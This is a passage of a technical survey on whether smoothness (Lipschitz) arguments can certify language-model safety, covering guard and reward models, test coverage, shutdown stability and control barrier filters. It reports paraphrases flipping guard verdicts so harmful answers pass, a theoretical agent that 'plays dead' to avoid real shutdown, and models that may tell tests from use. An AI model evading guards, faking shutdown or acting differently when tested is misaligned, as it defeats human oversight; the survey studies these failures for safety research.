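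The best result was an overlap of 0.02, from the Dutch model GroNLP on short descriptions of job skills. The multilingual model LaBSE had overlaps from 0.20 to 0.56 across six collections of text. MPNet and RobBERTa had overlaps between 0.94 and 0.99 on all six, so inserting "not" had almost the same effect as inserting an article. The overlap doesn't show which insertion had the larger effect. FastText, an older method, had an overlap of 0.67 on the job skills, but it placed the sentences with "not" closer to the originals than those with an article.

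Separation was usually worse in longer sentences. GroNLP's overlap on Dutch web text was 0.09 for short sentences and 0.29 for the full range of lengths. One inserted word is a smaller part of a longer text, so it tends to move the vector less. The harm a one-word change can do doesn't shrink in the same way. For example, a missing "not" is as dangerous on page three of a discharge letter as in a one-line note.

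Random insertion often produces ungrammatical sentences, in which "not" may not reverse the meaning. Inserting an article can change the meaning too, since "a bike" and "the bike" differ. It is also odd that many of MPNet's similarities were near −1 after only one word was inserted. Keuren and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to token position, but a fault in the set-up is also possible, because *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) cites earlier findings that pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get very similar vectors.

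Embeddings can also fail to separate a text from its properly written negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* compares a headline about a polar bear study that may help fight obesity with a paraphrase and a negation of it. People rated the paraphrase's similarity to the headline 0.96 out of 1, but most of the embeddings tested did not place the paraphrase clearly closer to the headline than the negation was. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* further trains embedding models on contrasting examples written by a language model. This could improve how they handle negation, but an embedding that handles "not" correctly may still fail to distinguish two doses.

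Replacing words can reverse a text's stance without using a negation such as "not". *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) studies automatic rewriting of toxic posts and describes a case where replacing a few words kept most of the post but turned a correction of someone else's remark into its opposite. The rewrite would still score high enough on similarity to count as faithful.

### Do judges give paraphrases the same score?

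Paraphrases test the reverse case, where the words change but the harm stays the same. *Guard models* such as Llama Guard 3 screen a chatbot's responses. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) give an example in which a guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, below the cut-off of 0.5.

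An embedding that captures meaning would place these two refusals close together. If they were 0.1 apart, the guard's score would need a Lipschitz constant of at least 5.7. For a guard like this, the constant has to grow as the embedding gets better at placing paraphrases close together.

Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models by paraphrasing responses and counting how often at least one paraphrase changed the verdict. This happened for less than 1% of the responses that a guard had confidently scored as safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently scored as unsafe. Counting any change is a fair measure of the danger that someone gets a harmful answer past the guard, because they need only one paraphrase that works. However, figures of exactly 50% and 75% suggest that some of these groups were small. The same 4-billion-parameter model wrote and checked the paraphrases, so some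 of them may have lost the harmful content.

The researchers then trained the guards to give every paraphrase of a response the same score. Using the average score as the target reduced the number of flips, but partly by pushing scores upwards, towards safe. In the larger models, no responses remained in the confidently unsafe group, and accuracy fell slightly. Fewer flips alone therefore don't show that a guard has improved, because a guard that called everything safe would never flip.

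A more cautious target, which usually leans towards the less safe scores, worked better. It reduced the average flip rate of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 from 44.5% to 24.7% and raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 74.5%. On styles absent from the training, such as legalese and pirate talk, the flip rate fell for unsafe and ambiguous responses but rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for confidently safe ones.

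*Reward models*, which score responses during the training of chatbots, have similar problems. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model still prefers the better of two responses after changes that should not affect the ranking. The 28 kinds of change include paraphrasing, adding typing errors and deleting one random word. Across these changes, the accuracy of a conventionally trained model on safety comparisons fell from 84.6% to 75.3%. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by 11.8 percentage points on safety comparisons, compared with 4.9 to 6.6 points on ordinary chat, difficult chat and reasoning.

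Training the model to score paraphrases alike more than halved the fall in accuracy on paraphrased safety comparisons, to 3.9 points. Across all the changes, its accuracy on safety fell by only 5.8 points, from 78.9% to 73.1%, but it was less accurate than the conventional model both before and after the changes. In the other three categories, it was more accurate than the conventional model after the changes.

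Verdicts can change even when the text being judged stays the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*) asked language models to judge records of AI agents' actions against a written safety policy. They then reworded the policy, using only versions that three annotators had certified as equivalent. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that changed when they repeated the identical prompt. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front had the largest effect.

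The paper describes this as comparable to the judges' response to a real change of policy, which is hard to accept because switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts. GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable judge tested, changed its verdicts no more often when the policy was reworded than when the same wording was repeated. Weng and colleagues still class 31% of its changed verdicts as unreasonable because they came on clear cases under equivalent policies, but these could be ordinary variation between runs. For the other judges, a Lipschitz constant estimated from their scores may hold for only one wording of the policy.

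### How large is a transformer's Lipschitz constant?

The tests so far compare individual texts. A bound on the whole network would cover every input at once, but standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. A small example shows why. Suppose each token is a single number, and a token at $x$ attends to two others at $a$ and $-a$, with relevance scores $ax$ and $-ax$. The output is

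$$\frac{a\,e^{ax} - a\,e^{-ax}}{e^{ax} + e^{-ax}} = a \tanh(ax),$$

and its slope at $x = 0$ is $a^2$. The slope is 1 when $a = 1$ and 100 when $a = 10$, and it has no upper limit. Moving $x$ changes the weights in proportion to $a$, and those weights then multiply vectors that are also of size $a$.

A *global* Lipschitz constant has to hold for every input, while a *local* one has to hold only within a given region. Luo and colleagues note that attention is locally but not globally Lipschitz. The lack of a global constant matters less for text because a vocabulary has a longest embedding, so all tokens and all blends of them lie within some ball. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) gives a bound for attention inside a ball that grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so a prompt 100 times as long can have a bound ten times as large.

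Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep the Lipschitz constant small. After every training step, they limited how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector. They also reduced the attention scores and removed *layer normalisation*, which rescales vectors to a standard size and can greatly magnify changes to very short ones. Finally, they replaced the usual sum of each layer's input and output with a weighted average, because the sum can double the constant even when the layer's own constant is 1.

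They trained several versions with 145 million parameters on internet text and measured how often each predicted the next token correctly:

| Largest stretch allowed per matrix | Proved Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |
| No limit (ordinary transformer) | None | 39.4% |

The version that matched the ordinary transformer also needed four times as much training text. On a much easier task, a 2-million-parameter model trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2.

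Even a bound of 10 only loosely limits how much a single token's logit can change. Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by their *root mean square*, the square root of the average squared change per coordinate. If the input embeddings move by 0.01 on this scale, the logits can move by up to 0.1. Spread evenly, that changes each logit by 0.1. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one logit could instead change by 22 while the others stay fixed. That would raise the probability of the overdose in the dosage example from 0.047 to nearly 1.

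A bound of $10^{264}$ guarantees that the logits stay within 0.1 on the same scale only if the input moves by no more than $10^{-265}$. The smallest positive number that the common 32-bit format can store is about $10^{-45}$, so any change to the input in that format would be too large.

The bound is almost certainly far above the true constant, because it multiplies the worst case of each layer. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so their combined constant is 1, but multiplying their separate constants gives 100. After ten such pairs, the calculated bound is $10^{20}$ and the true constant is still 1. The product would be exact only if the direction each layer stretches most were also the one the next layer stretches most.

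Attention makes the bound even looser, because its local constant depends on the size of the vectors it receives. Newhouse and colleagues therefore first bound how large these vectors could become at each layer, again assuming the worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest vector entry was only 160 in the model with the $10^{264}$ bound, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. This is good evidence that the model operates far from the worst case, but it does not guarantee the same for inputs outside the batch. Computing the exact constant is hard even for simpler networks. Methods for tighter bounds exist, and *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites an attention layer whose constant is 1 by construction.

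Measured slopes are much smaller, but a sample can only give a lower bound on the constant. The slope of 6.2 that Marro and colleagues measured could be far below the true maximum. They took 40 steps along a path, so a probability that jumped from 0 to 1 within one step would give a measured slope of about 40, however steep the real jump was. Their measurements also follow one straight line between two words, while an attacker can move in any direction. The slope measured for log-likelihood under random noise has the same limitation.

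In the earlier example, a judge with a constant of 2 gave a certified radius of 0.2 around a point with a harm score of 0.1. Suppose 2 were only the steepest slope in a sample, and the score rose with a slope of 20 in some direction nobody sampled. The score would then reach the cut-off of 0.5 at a distance of 0.02, and the remaining 90% of the radius in that direction could be harmful. A local certificate avoids the enormous global bounds, but it still needs a proven upper limit on the slope at every point in the ball.

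## Does safety shown in tests carry over to nearby untested cases?

With a proven Lipschitz constant $L$, each test covers a ball of untested cases, so enough tests could bound the risk of every prompt. Suppose that every prompt $x$ lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some tested prompt $a$ in the embedding. Its expected risk then satisfies

$$R(x) \le R(a) + L\,d(x,a) \le R(a) + L\varepsilon.$$

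If $L = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and every tested prompt has a risk of at most 0.1, then every untested prompt has a risk of at most 0.2. The same argument works for finished texts, with $r$ in place of $R$.

### How many tests would cover the space?

The number of tests grows exponentially with the dimension of the embedding. In $d$ dimensions, a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ has $\varepsilon^d$ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. So $N$ of the small balls can cover the large one only if $N\varepsilon^d \ge 1$, which means

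$$N \ge (1/\varepsilon)^d.$$

In 10 dimensions with a spacing of 0.01, this is at least $10^{20}$ tests, or about 3,000 years of work at a billion tests per second. The true number is higher because the small balls overlap. For an upper limit, we can add tests one at a time, each farther than $\varepsilon$ from all the others, until no such point is left. Balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around these tests do not overlap and all fit inside a ball of radius $1 + \varepsilon/2$, so there are at most $(1 + 2/\varepsilon)^d$ tests, or about $10^{23}$.

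A spacing of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ isn't especially fine. The dosage pair requires $L$ to be at least 50, so $L\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5. Even if every tested text scored 0, the upper bound for the others would be no lower than 0.5, the cut-off for "harmful".

Most points in the ball correspond to no text, so the tests only have to cover the region where real prompts lie. With 100 test points along each dimension, about a million tests might be enough if that region were flat and three-dimensional. Robinson and colleagues' median estimate for the space around a single token in Mistral7B was 48 dimensions, which would require $100^{48}$, or $10^{96}$, tests.

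An operator could instead check prompts as they arrive, and let the chatbot answer only if $R(a) + L\,d(x,a)$ is below a chosen limit for some tested prompt $a$. The tests then don't have to cover every possible prompt, and the share of prompts rejected shows how much of the incoming traffic they fail to cover. With $L = 50$ and a limit of 0.1, however, a tested prompt with zero risk covers only prompts within 0.002 of it, and few real prompts may be that close.

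### When users' prompts differ from the test prompts

Bounding the average risk is easier than bounding the risk of every prompt, but the average can change if users' prompts differ from testers' prompts in a *distribution shift*. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) gives a medical example. People in high-altitude cities have lower blood oxygen than people at sea level, so records from the two places follow different distributions.

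Let $P$ be the distribution of test prompts and $Q$ the distribution of users' prompts. Pair each test prompt $X$ with a user's prompt $Y$ in any way that preserves both distributions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R(Y)] - \mathbb{E}[R(X)] = \mathbb{E}[R(Y) - R(X)] \le L\,\mathbb{E}[d(X,Y)].$$

This holds for every pairing, so we can choose the one with the smallest average distance. That smallest average is the Wasserstein distance $W(P,Q)$, so average risk changes by at most $L\,W(P,Q)$.

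Unlike total variation distance, the Wasserstein distance stays small when every prompt changes slightly. Suppose testers never end a prompt with a full stop and users always do, which moves each prompt by 0.001. No prompt appears in both groups, so the total variation distance is 1 and its bound is useless. The Wasserstein distance is 0.001, so with $L = 50$ the average risk changes by at most 0.05. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out a similar advantage for the output of learning algorithms, where measures based on probability ratios fail if one distribution gives zero probability to something that the other produces even rarely.

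The bound is only as accurate as the estimate of the constant $L$. Suppose an update changes 1% of a chatbot's answers from "take 5 mg" to "take 50 mg", and these two answers are 0.02 apart. The Wasserstein distance is then 0.0002, and $L = 50$ gives a bound of 0.01, which equals the rise in risk. An analyst who had estimated $L = 2$ from other texts would calculate a bound of 0.0004, 25 times too low.

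The Wasserstein distance is also hard to estimate in many dimensions, for the same reason that covering the space takes so many tests. With a million test prompts in the 10-dimensional unit ball, balls of radius 0.2 around the prompts fill at most $10^6 \times 0.2^{10}$, or about 10%, of the volume. If users' prompts are spread evenly over the unit ball, at least about 90% of them lie more than 0.2 from every test, so the Wasserstein distance between the tests and the users' prompts is at least about 0.18. This is true even if the tests are a random sample from the users' own distribution, where ordinary sampling bounds apply without any measure of distance.

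### Predicting failures with a surrogate model

Instead of bounding the risk of untested prompts, one can predict it with a *surrogate*, a cheap statistical model of where the language model fails. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, use a *Gaussian process*, which treats the unknown scores as random quantities that follow a joint bell curve. A *kernel* specifies how strongly the scores of any two prompts are correlated. After a single exact test of prompt $a$ with score $y$, the predicted score for $x$ is

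$$\mu + \rho\,(y - \mu), \qquad \text{with standard deviation } \sigma\sqrt{1 - \rho^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation before the test, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores. A test therefore says a lot about strongly correlated prompts and almost nothing about uncorrelated ones. To estimate a failure rate, the program averages the predictions over all prompts, and it chooses each new test to reduce the uncertainty of that average as much as possible.

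Huang and colleagues get the correlations in two ways. The first uses other language models' results on the same questions and doesn't require a distance between texts. If the same models tend to fail two questions, the scores on those questions are correlated. The second uses a Matérn kernel, in which the correlation falls as the distance between the prompts' embeddings grows.

On four benchmarks, the most reliable version, which uses other models' results, needed 8 to 65 times fewer tests than competing methods to reach an error of at most one percentage point. The table shows errors in the estimated failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on four safety benchmarks, after testing 1% of each. Gemini acts as a judge in these benchmarks, and a failure is a judgment that differs from the human safety label.

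| Benchmark | Random tests | Other models' results | Embeddings | Tuned embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.178 | 0.253 |
| DIVE | 0.108 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 0.034 |
| Jigsaw | 0.053 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| ToxicChat | 0.064 | 0.002 | 0.125 | 0.099 |

The version with other models' results beat random testing on all nine benchmarks in the study. The version with ordinary embeddings beat it on two, and the one with tuned embeddings on four. Oddly, ordinary embeddings beat it on six when the surrogate had no earlier results for the model or the benchmark. With so few benchmarks, luck probably plays a large part. Still, the results give little support to the idea that prompts with nearby embeddings fail together reliably enough for embeddings to replace testing.

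Embeddings were more useful for finding failures. When the program chose questions that its surrogate marked as likely failures, Gemini got 48% of them wrong on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 17% of random questions. On school mathematics, the figures were 30% and 7%. This kind of search can succeed even if the surrogate misses many failures, because every question it proposes is actually tested.

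A sharp jump in risk causes the largest surrogate errors when the two texts are close together. This example uses the simplest Matérn kernel, with correlation $e^{-d/\ell}$ at distance $d$, $\ell = 0.5$, and an initial mean and standard deviation of 0.5 each. The two dosage instructions are 0.02 apart, so their correlation is 0.96. After "take 5 mg" scores 0, the predicted score for "take 50 mg" is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The true score of 1 is seven standard deviations above that prediction. With Matérn-3/2, a smoother kernel in common use, the true score is about 30 standard deviations above the prediction.

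The search would also be unlikely to test the overdose. It picks the most uncertain prompt among those whose predicted score plus $\beta$ standard deviations reaches the failure threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the overdose qualifies only if $\beta$ is at least 3.5. Testing the overdose would not fully solve the problem if the surrogate allows for noisy scores. With a noise level of 0.3, the surrogate would predict 0.45 for the correct dose and 0.55 for the overdose, even after being fitted to both true scores. A shorter $\ell$ would separate the two, but the same $\ell$ applies everywhere, so each test would then cover much less of the space.

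Huang and colleagues prove a bound for the version that uses other models' results. The bound limits how far the estimate can be from the one that the correct mean and kernel would give, not from the actual failure rate. It also assumes that scores are normally distributed, although every score is 0 or 1. It is informative only if the number of earlier models grows faster than the number of test questions, and the experiments used 16 models.

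### Will an agent that shuts down in tests also shut down in use?

An AI agent acts over many steps, and each action affects what it reads next, so a small change at the start can grow. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one setting will behave the same way in a similar one. They use a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, and the probability of reaching each next state after each action.

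For a language-model agent, a state consists of the embedding of the text so far, taken from one of the model's layers, and any facts about the world that the model can't see. The embedding is the continuous object. An action is a token, and the *policy* $\pi$ is the language model, which turns an embedding into next-token probabilities. In some states, called safe, the agent has permanently shut down. The risk is the probability that the agent never reaches a safe state, whatever it writes along the way.

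A new setting can move the embeddings, for instance because users phrase their requests differently, or it can change how the world responds to an action. Gunter and colleagues measure both with

$$\lVert \delta M \rVert = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|S|\; b \sum_i |\delta s_i| \;+\; \sum_{i,a,j} |\delta P(s_i, a, s_j)|.$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $\delta s_i$ is the movement of state $i$, and $\delta P$ is the change in the probability of going from state $i$ to state $j$ after action $a$. The number $b$ bounds the policy's derivative, so if a state moves a small distance, the absolute changes in its token probabilities add up to at most $b$ times that distance. The factor of one half appears because some tokens gain exactly as much probability as others lose. The factor $|S|$ appears because the proof bounds the change separately for each possible next state and adds the results.

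Their Theorem 6.5 has three parts. The probability of shutdown can jump upwards after an arbitrarily small change in the setting. It can't jump downwards. And for small enough changes, the drop is less than $\lVert \delta M \rVert$ multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda_1}\left(1 + \frac{1}{1-\lambda_1}\right)|S_{\text{safe}}|,$$

where $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of safe states. To find $\lambda_1$, take the states from which the agent can still reach shutdown but hasn't yet, and write down the probabilities of moving among them as a matrix. Its largest eigenvalue is $\lambda_1$. If there is only one such state and the agent stays there with probability 0.9 at each step, $\lambda_1$ is 0.9 and the agent takes 10 steps on average to leave.

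The two terms come from summing over the number of steps $t$ that an agent can spend among the undecided states before shutting down on the next step. A small change in the transition probabilities can alter that final step, which contributes $1 + \lambda_1 + \lambda_1^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\lambda_1)$. It can also alter any of the $t$ earlier steps, which contributes $1 + 2\lambda_1 + 3\lambda_1^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\lambda_1)^2$.

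The constant for each safe state is $10 \times 11 = 110$ when $\lambda_1 = 0.9$ and $100 \times 101 = 10{,}100$ when $\lambda_1 = 0.99$. An agent that takes longer to shut down has more chances to go wrong, so the guarantee is weaker.

If we give an agent that never shuts down a 0.001 chance of shutting down at each step, its probability of eventual shutdown jumps from 0 to 1. Downward changes are gradual. Suppose the agent with one undecided state shuts down with probability 0.1 per step, and a change in the setting moves 0.001 of the per-step probability from staying in the undecided state to entering a trap. The probability of eventual shutdown falls from 1 to $0.1/0.101$, or about 0.990. If the agent has only one action, this change has size 0.002, so the drop is about 5 times the size of the change, while the theorem's bound is 110 times.

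The factor $|S|$ is a bigger problem than the loose constant. With 1,000 states, one of them safe, $b = 1$ and $\lambda_1 = 0.9$, $\lVert \delta M \rVert$ has to be below 0.00009 to guarantee a drop of less than 0.01. The embeddings can then move by an average of about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ each. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 would multiply $b$ by ten in the dosage example, and greedy decoding has no finite $b$.

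If each state contains the whole text so far, no state ever repeats, so all the eigenvalues are zero and the constant falls to 2 for each safe state. But the number of states becomes enormous. Hydari and Iqbal counted $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ texts of 20 tokens. With that many texts and $b = 1$, moving a single state by 0.01 makes $\lVert \delta M \rVert$ about $5 \times 10^{91}$.

Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful, and that the policy's largest gradient may be very large. The Lipschitz bounds for real transformers suggest that any provable $b$ would be very large. The theorem also establishes that some range of "small enough" changes exists, but not how wide it is. Gunter and colleagues also worry that more capable models will be better at telling tests from real use. The embeddings of the two would then move apart, although developers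 could at least measure this. Changes in how often users make each kind of request are easier to handle, because the probability of shutdown is a weighted average over starting states.

Their definition of safety is also narrow. An agent that does harm or resists shutdown for a while still counts as safe if it shuts down later. Any agent with a tiny chance of shutting down at every step also counts as safe, however long it is likely to run.

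### Playing dead

Gunter and colleagues also study agents that choose nearly the best possible actions for a known reward. These agents' policies can change with the setting, so the researchers use a different measure of similarity, the *bisimulation metric*. Two states are close in this metric if every action brings similar rewards in both and leads to similar states. The metric compares the next states using a Wasserstein distance based on the metric itself, so it takes the whole future into account.

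Suppose every policy within some margin of the best one shuts down within $N$ steps on average. The paper proves that in any sufficiently similar setting, every policy within half that margin shuts down within $N + 1$ steps. This requires the safe states to be *isolated*, meaning that no other state is very close to them.

Without isolation, the result is false. A counterexample adds a state in which the agent appears to have shut down but can choose an action that wakes it with probability $\delta$ per step, for a reward of $\delta$, and redirects every path to shutdown to this state. The distance between the false shutdown and the real one is at most $\delta/(1 - \gamma + \gamma\delta)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight the agent gives to the next step's reward relative to the current one. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this is less than 0.01. A nearly optimal agent follows its old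 route, stays inactive for about 1,000 steps, then wakes up and continues, so it never really shuts down. The paper compares this to digital organisms that "played dead" in evolution experiments.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about language models. Redirecting the paths is a large change under that theorem's metric, because they lead to a different state, but a small change under the bisimulation metric, because the two states behave almost alike. The isolation assumption rules out the awkward case, much as requiring a gap between safe and dangerous texts would rule out the dosage pair.

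### Smooth encoders and smooth scorers

Other theorems assume that something other than the risk is smooth. *HalluGuard* assumes that the text encoder is Lipschitz, which holds almost automatically, and that the *mean response*, the average embedding of the model's answers, is twice differentiable as a function of the model's internal state. This second assumption is also mild under ordinary sampling with a length limit, because the mean is then a finite sum of embeddings weighted by smooth probabilities. Greedy and top-$p$ decoding can violate it.

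The resulting theorem bounds the distance between the embedding of the model's answer and that of the correct answer. This distance is a poor measure of harm, because "take 50 mg" is only 0.02 from "take 5 mg". To turn the distance into risk, an analyst would still need a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast risk can change as the embedding changes. One of the bound's two terms contains the factor $e^{\beta T} - 1$, where $T$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $\beta$ is the growth rate of errors per token. With $\beta = 0.01$ and 1,000 tokens, this factor is about 22,000, whereas embeddings of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. Sampling more answers shrinks this term, but only because the term describes the average of those answers, so the improvement does not apply to the single answer a patient reads.

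The paper's practical detector, a score inspired by the bound, works fairly well. On the RAGTruth benchmark with the model QwQ-32B, it ranked a false answer as more suspicious than a correct one 84.6% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the next best method. This result supports the detector but doesn't test the bound, whose constants nobody has measured.

*Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs mathematical proofs and programs by rewriting the faulty steps between two parts that a program has checked. The paper's theory assumes that a repair's logical score is smooth, specifically Lipschitz in the average of the repair's token embeddings, and that the checking program accepts a repair exactly when this score reaches a threshold.

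No finite Lipschitz constant can make both assumptions true for a checker whose verdicts depend on word order. The instructions "pay A, not B" and "pay B, not A" contain the same tokens, so their average embeddings are identical. Because the distance between them is zero, their scores must be equal, and the threshold gives both the same verdict. But if A is the right payee, a correct checker must accept the first and reject the second. The same problem arises with $7 - 3$ and $3 - 7$.

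Cheng and colleagues concede that changing one token can make a correct proof incorrect, so they interpret their theorem as a statement about average quality rather than about individual outputs. This interpretation doesn't help with the payments, because a model that always pays the wrong person has exactly the same average score as one that always pays the right person.

The theorem's conclusion is also impossible for some thresholds. It requires the average score to exceed the threshold by a margin that approaches the threshold as the training data grow. With a threshold of 0.6, the minimum average score would approach 1.2, but scores can't exceed 1.

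The system repaired 73.8% of faulty solutions. Its reliability comes from the checking program, which examines the text directly, without an embedding. Replacing that program with a language-model judge during training lowered accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems from 53.7% to 46.2%.

### Safety requirements can raise the constant

The arguments so far take the Lipschitz constant as given, but requiring an agent to be safe can change how smoothly its behaviour varies between tasks. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, study the map from a task to its best policy. If that map is steep, knowing the best policy for one task reveals little about the best policy for a similar one.

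They prove their result for a standard problem in control theory. A state $x$ changes at each step according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the agent's action and $w_t$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The task is a matrix $Q$ that sets the cost of each deviation from zero, and a fixed matrix $R$ sets the cost of acting. Without a safety requirement, the best policy minimises the average cost. With one, it minimises the cost under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. Let $K_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $K_{\text{safe}}$ be the maps from $Q$ to these two policies. Under certain conditions on the matrices,

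$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,\big(2 + 4\lVert B\rVert^2 \lVert R^{-1}\rVert\big)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}),$$

where $\mathrm{Lip}$ is the Lipschitz constant, $\lVert A\rVert$ is the most that $A$ can stretch a vector, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the matrices line up.

If $\alpha$, $\lVert B\rVert$ and $\lVert R^{-1}\rVert$ are all 1, the fraction is $1/(6\lVert A\rVert)$. The theorem then applies only when $\lVert A\rVert$ is below about 0.26, and $\lVert A\rVert$ must be below 1/6 for it to prove that safety raises the constant. In such a system, most of any deviation disappears within one step without any action. At $\lVert A\rVert = 0.01$, the constant is at least about 17 times as high with the safety requirement as without it. The ratio is this large partly because the ordinary policy hardly depends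 on the task in such a system. In all their simulations, Slutzky and colleagues estimated a higher constant for the safe policy, even where the theorem's conditions failed.

The covering argument needs many more tests when the constant $L$ is higher. If a safety requirement doubles $L$, the tests have to be twice as close together, which in 10 dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many tests.

The researchers also trained agents to imitate either a teacher that followed safety requirements or one that ignored them. They measured error as the difference between the agent's outputs and the teacher's, and these errors are not comparable across settings.

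| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear system | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden areas | 0.6 | 145 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Language-model agent | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Language-model agent | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

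The language-model agent, a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters, learned to handle customer records in a simulated web browser from safe and unsafe GPT-5.2 teachers. For example, the safe teacher warned users about invalid email addresses and notified them before saving personal information. The agent copied both teachers about equally well on training tasks. On new tasks, its error barely rose with the unsafe teacher but rose by more than half with the safe one.

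These errors measure imitation rather than harm, so an agent could differ from its safe teacher in harmless ways. The researchers also did not estimate a Lipschitz constant for the quadcopter or the language-model agent, and the safe teachers may be harder to copy for other reasons. But the results show that an agent with low error on training tasks can have a much larger error on new ones, particularly when it has to learn safety as well as the task.

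## Can control theory keep generation inside a safe region?

Control theory studies how to steer systems while they run. A safety filter checks a system's state at each moment and changes its course just enough to keep it inside a safe region, rather than predicting where it will go. Engineers use such filters on cars, drones and robots, and several research groups have adapted them to language models.

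### How a barrier works

The *state* $x$ is the list of numbers that describes the system now, and the *control* $u$ is whatever the filter can choose. For a car approaching a wall, the state is its position and the control is its speed. A *barrier function* $b$ is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the car, $b$ can be the distance to the wall in metres. The filter enforces

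$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, b$$

for some positive number $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second, a car 10 metres from the wall may approach at up to 5 metres per second, but at 1 metre it may move at only 0.5. The condition means that $e^{\alpha t}\, b$ never decreases, so $b(t) \ge e^{-\alpha t}\, b(0)$. If $b$ starts positive, it therefore stays positive.

A function is a *control barrier function* if, at every safe state, at least one available control satisfies the condition. The filter then picks the permitted control closest to the original command. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes using such filters to adjust a model's commands to a machine before the machine acts on them. The mathematics applies directly in that setting because the state is physical, but applying it to text requires first defining the state.

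When a system moves in steps, the condition becomes

$$b(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\, b(x_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1,$$

which gives $b(x_n) \ge (1-\alpha)^n\, b(x_0)$ after $n$ steps. This version needs no slopes and allows jumps of any size, but the filter must know where a step will land before the system takes it.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) point out in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* that enforcing the continuous condition only when the controller updates is not enough to guarantee safety. The car 1 metre from the wall may move at 0.5 metres per second, but if it holds that speed for three seconds until the next update, it hits the wall after two. They add a safety margin proportional to the time between updates, and show that a different calculation needs a margin at most half as large. An engineer can shrink either margin by updating more often, but a language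 model can't take steps smaller than one token.

### Controlling only the first token

Barrier methods for text can either remove dangerous candidates just before a token is sampled or act inside the network, a distinction that *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) also draws. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) takes the second approach. The state is the vectors of all the tokens, and "time" is depth in the network. The vectors move in steps as a text passes through the layers, and the paper models these steps as continuous motion. The method adds an extra token before the prompt, and a controller can move that token's vector freely at every depth.

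The barrier is $b = \gamma - c(y)$, where $y$ is the last token's vector, $c$ is a toxicity score and $\gamma$ is the highest score allowed. The controller acts on $y$ indirectly by moving the first token's vector, and attention carries the effect to the last. The control therefore directly affects the second time derivative of $b$ but not the first. To account for this, Silvestre and colleagues define $b_1 = db/dt + \alpha b$ and apply a barrier condition to $b_1$. As long as $b_1$ stays non-negative, $b$ satisfies the original barrier condition.

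The paper proves that $b$ is a valid barrier of this kind under two assumptions. The toxicity score must have a non-zero slope at every state that is not strictly inside the safe set, and moving the first vector must be able to push the last one in any direction. For any given state, the second assumption holds for almost every choice of attention weights. The proof of this uses the same argument about analytic functions that shows different prompts get different hidden states, but applies it to a determinant. If the pass starts in the safe set and the controller obeys the condition, the toxicity score stays at or below $\gamma$ at every depth. The paper doesn't design a controller or report any experiments.

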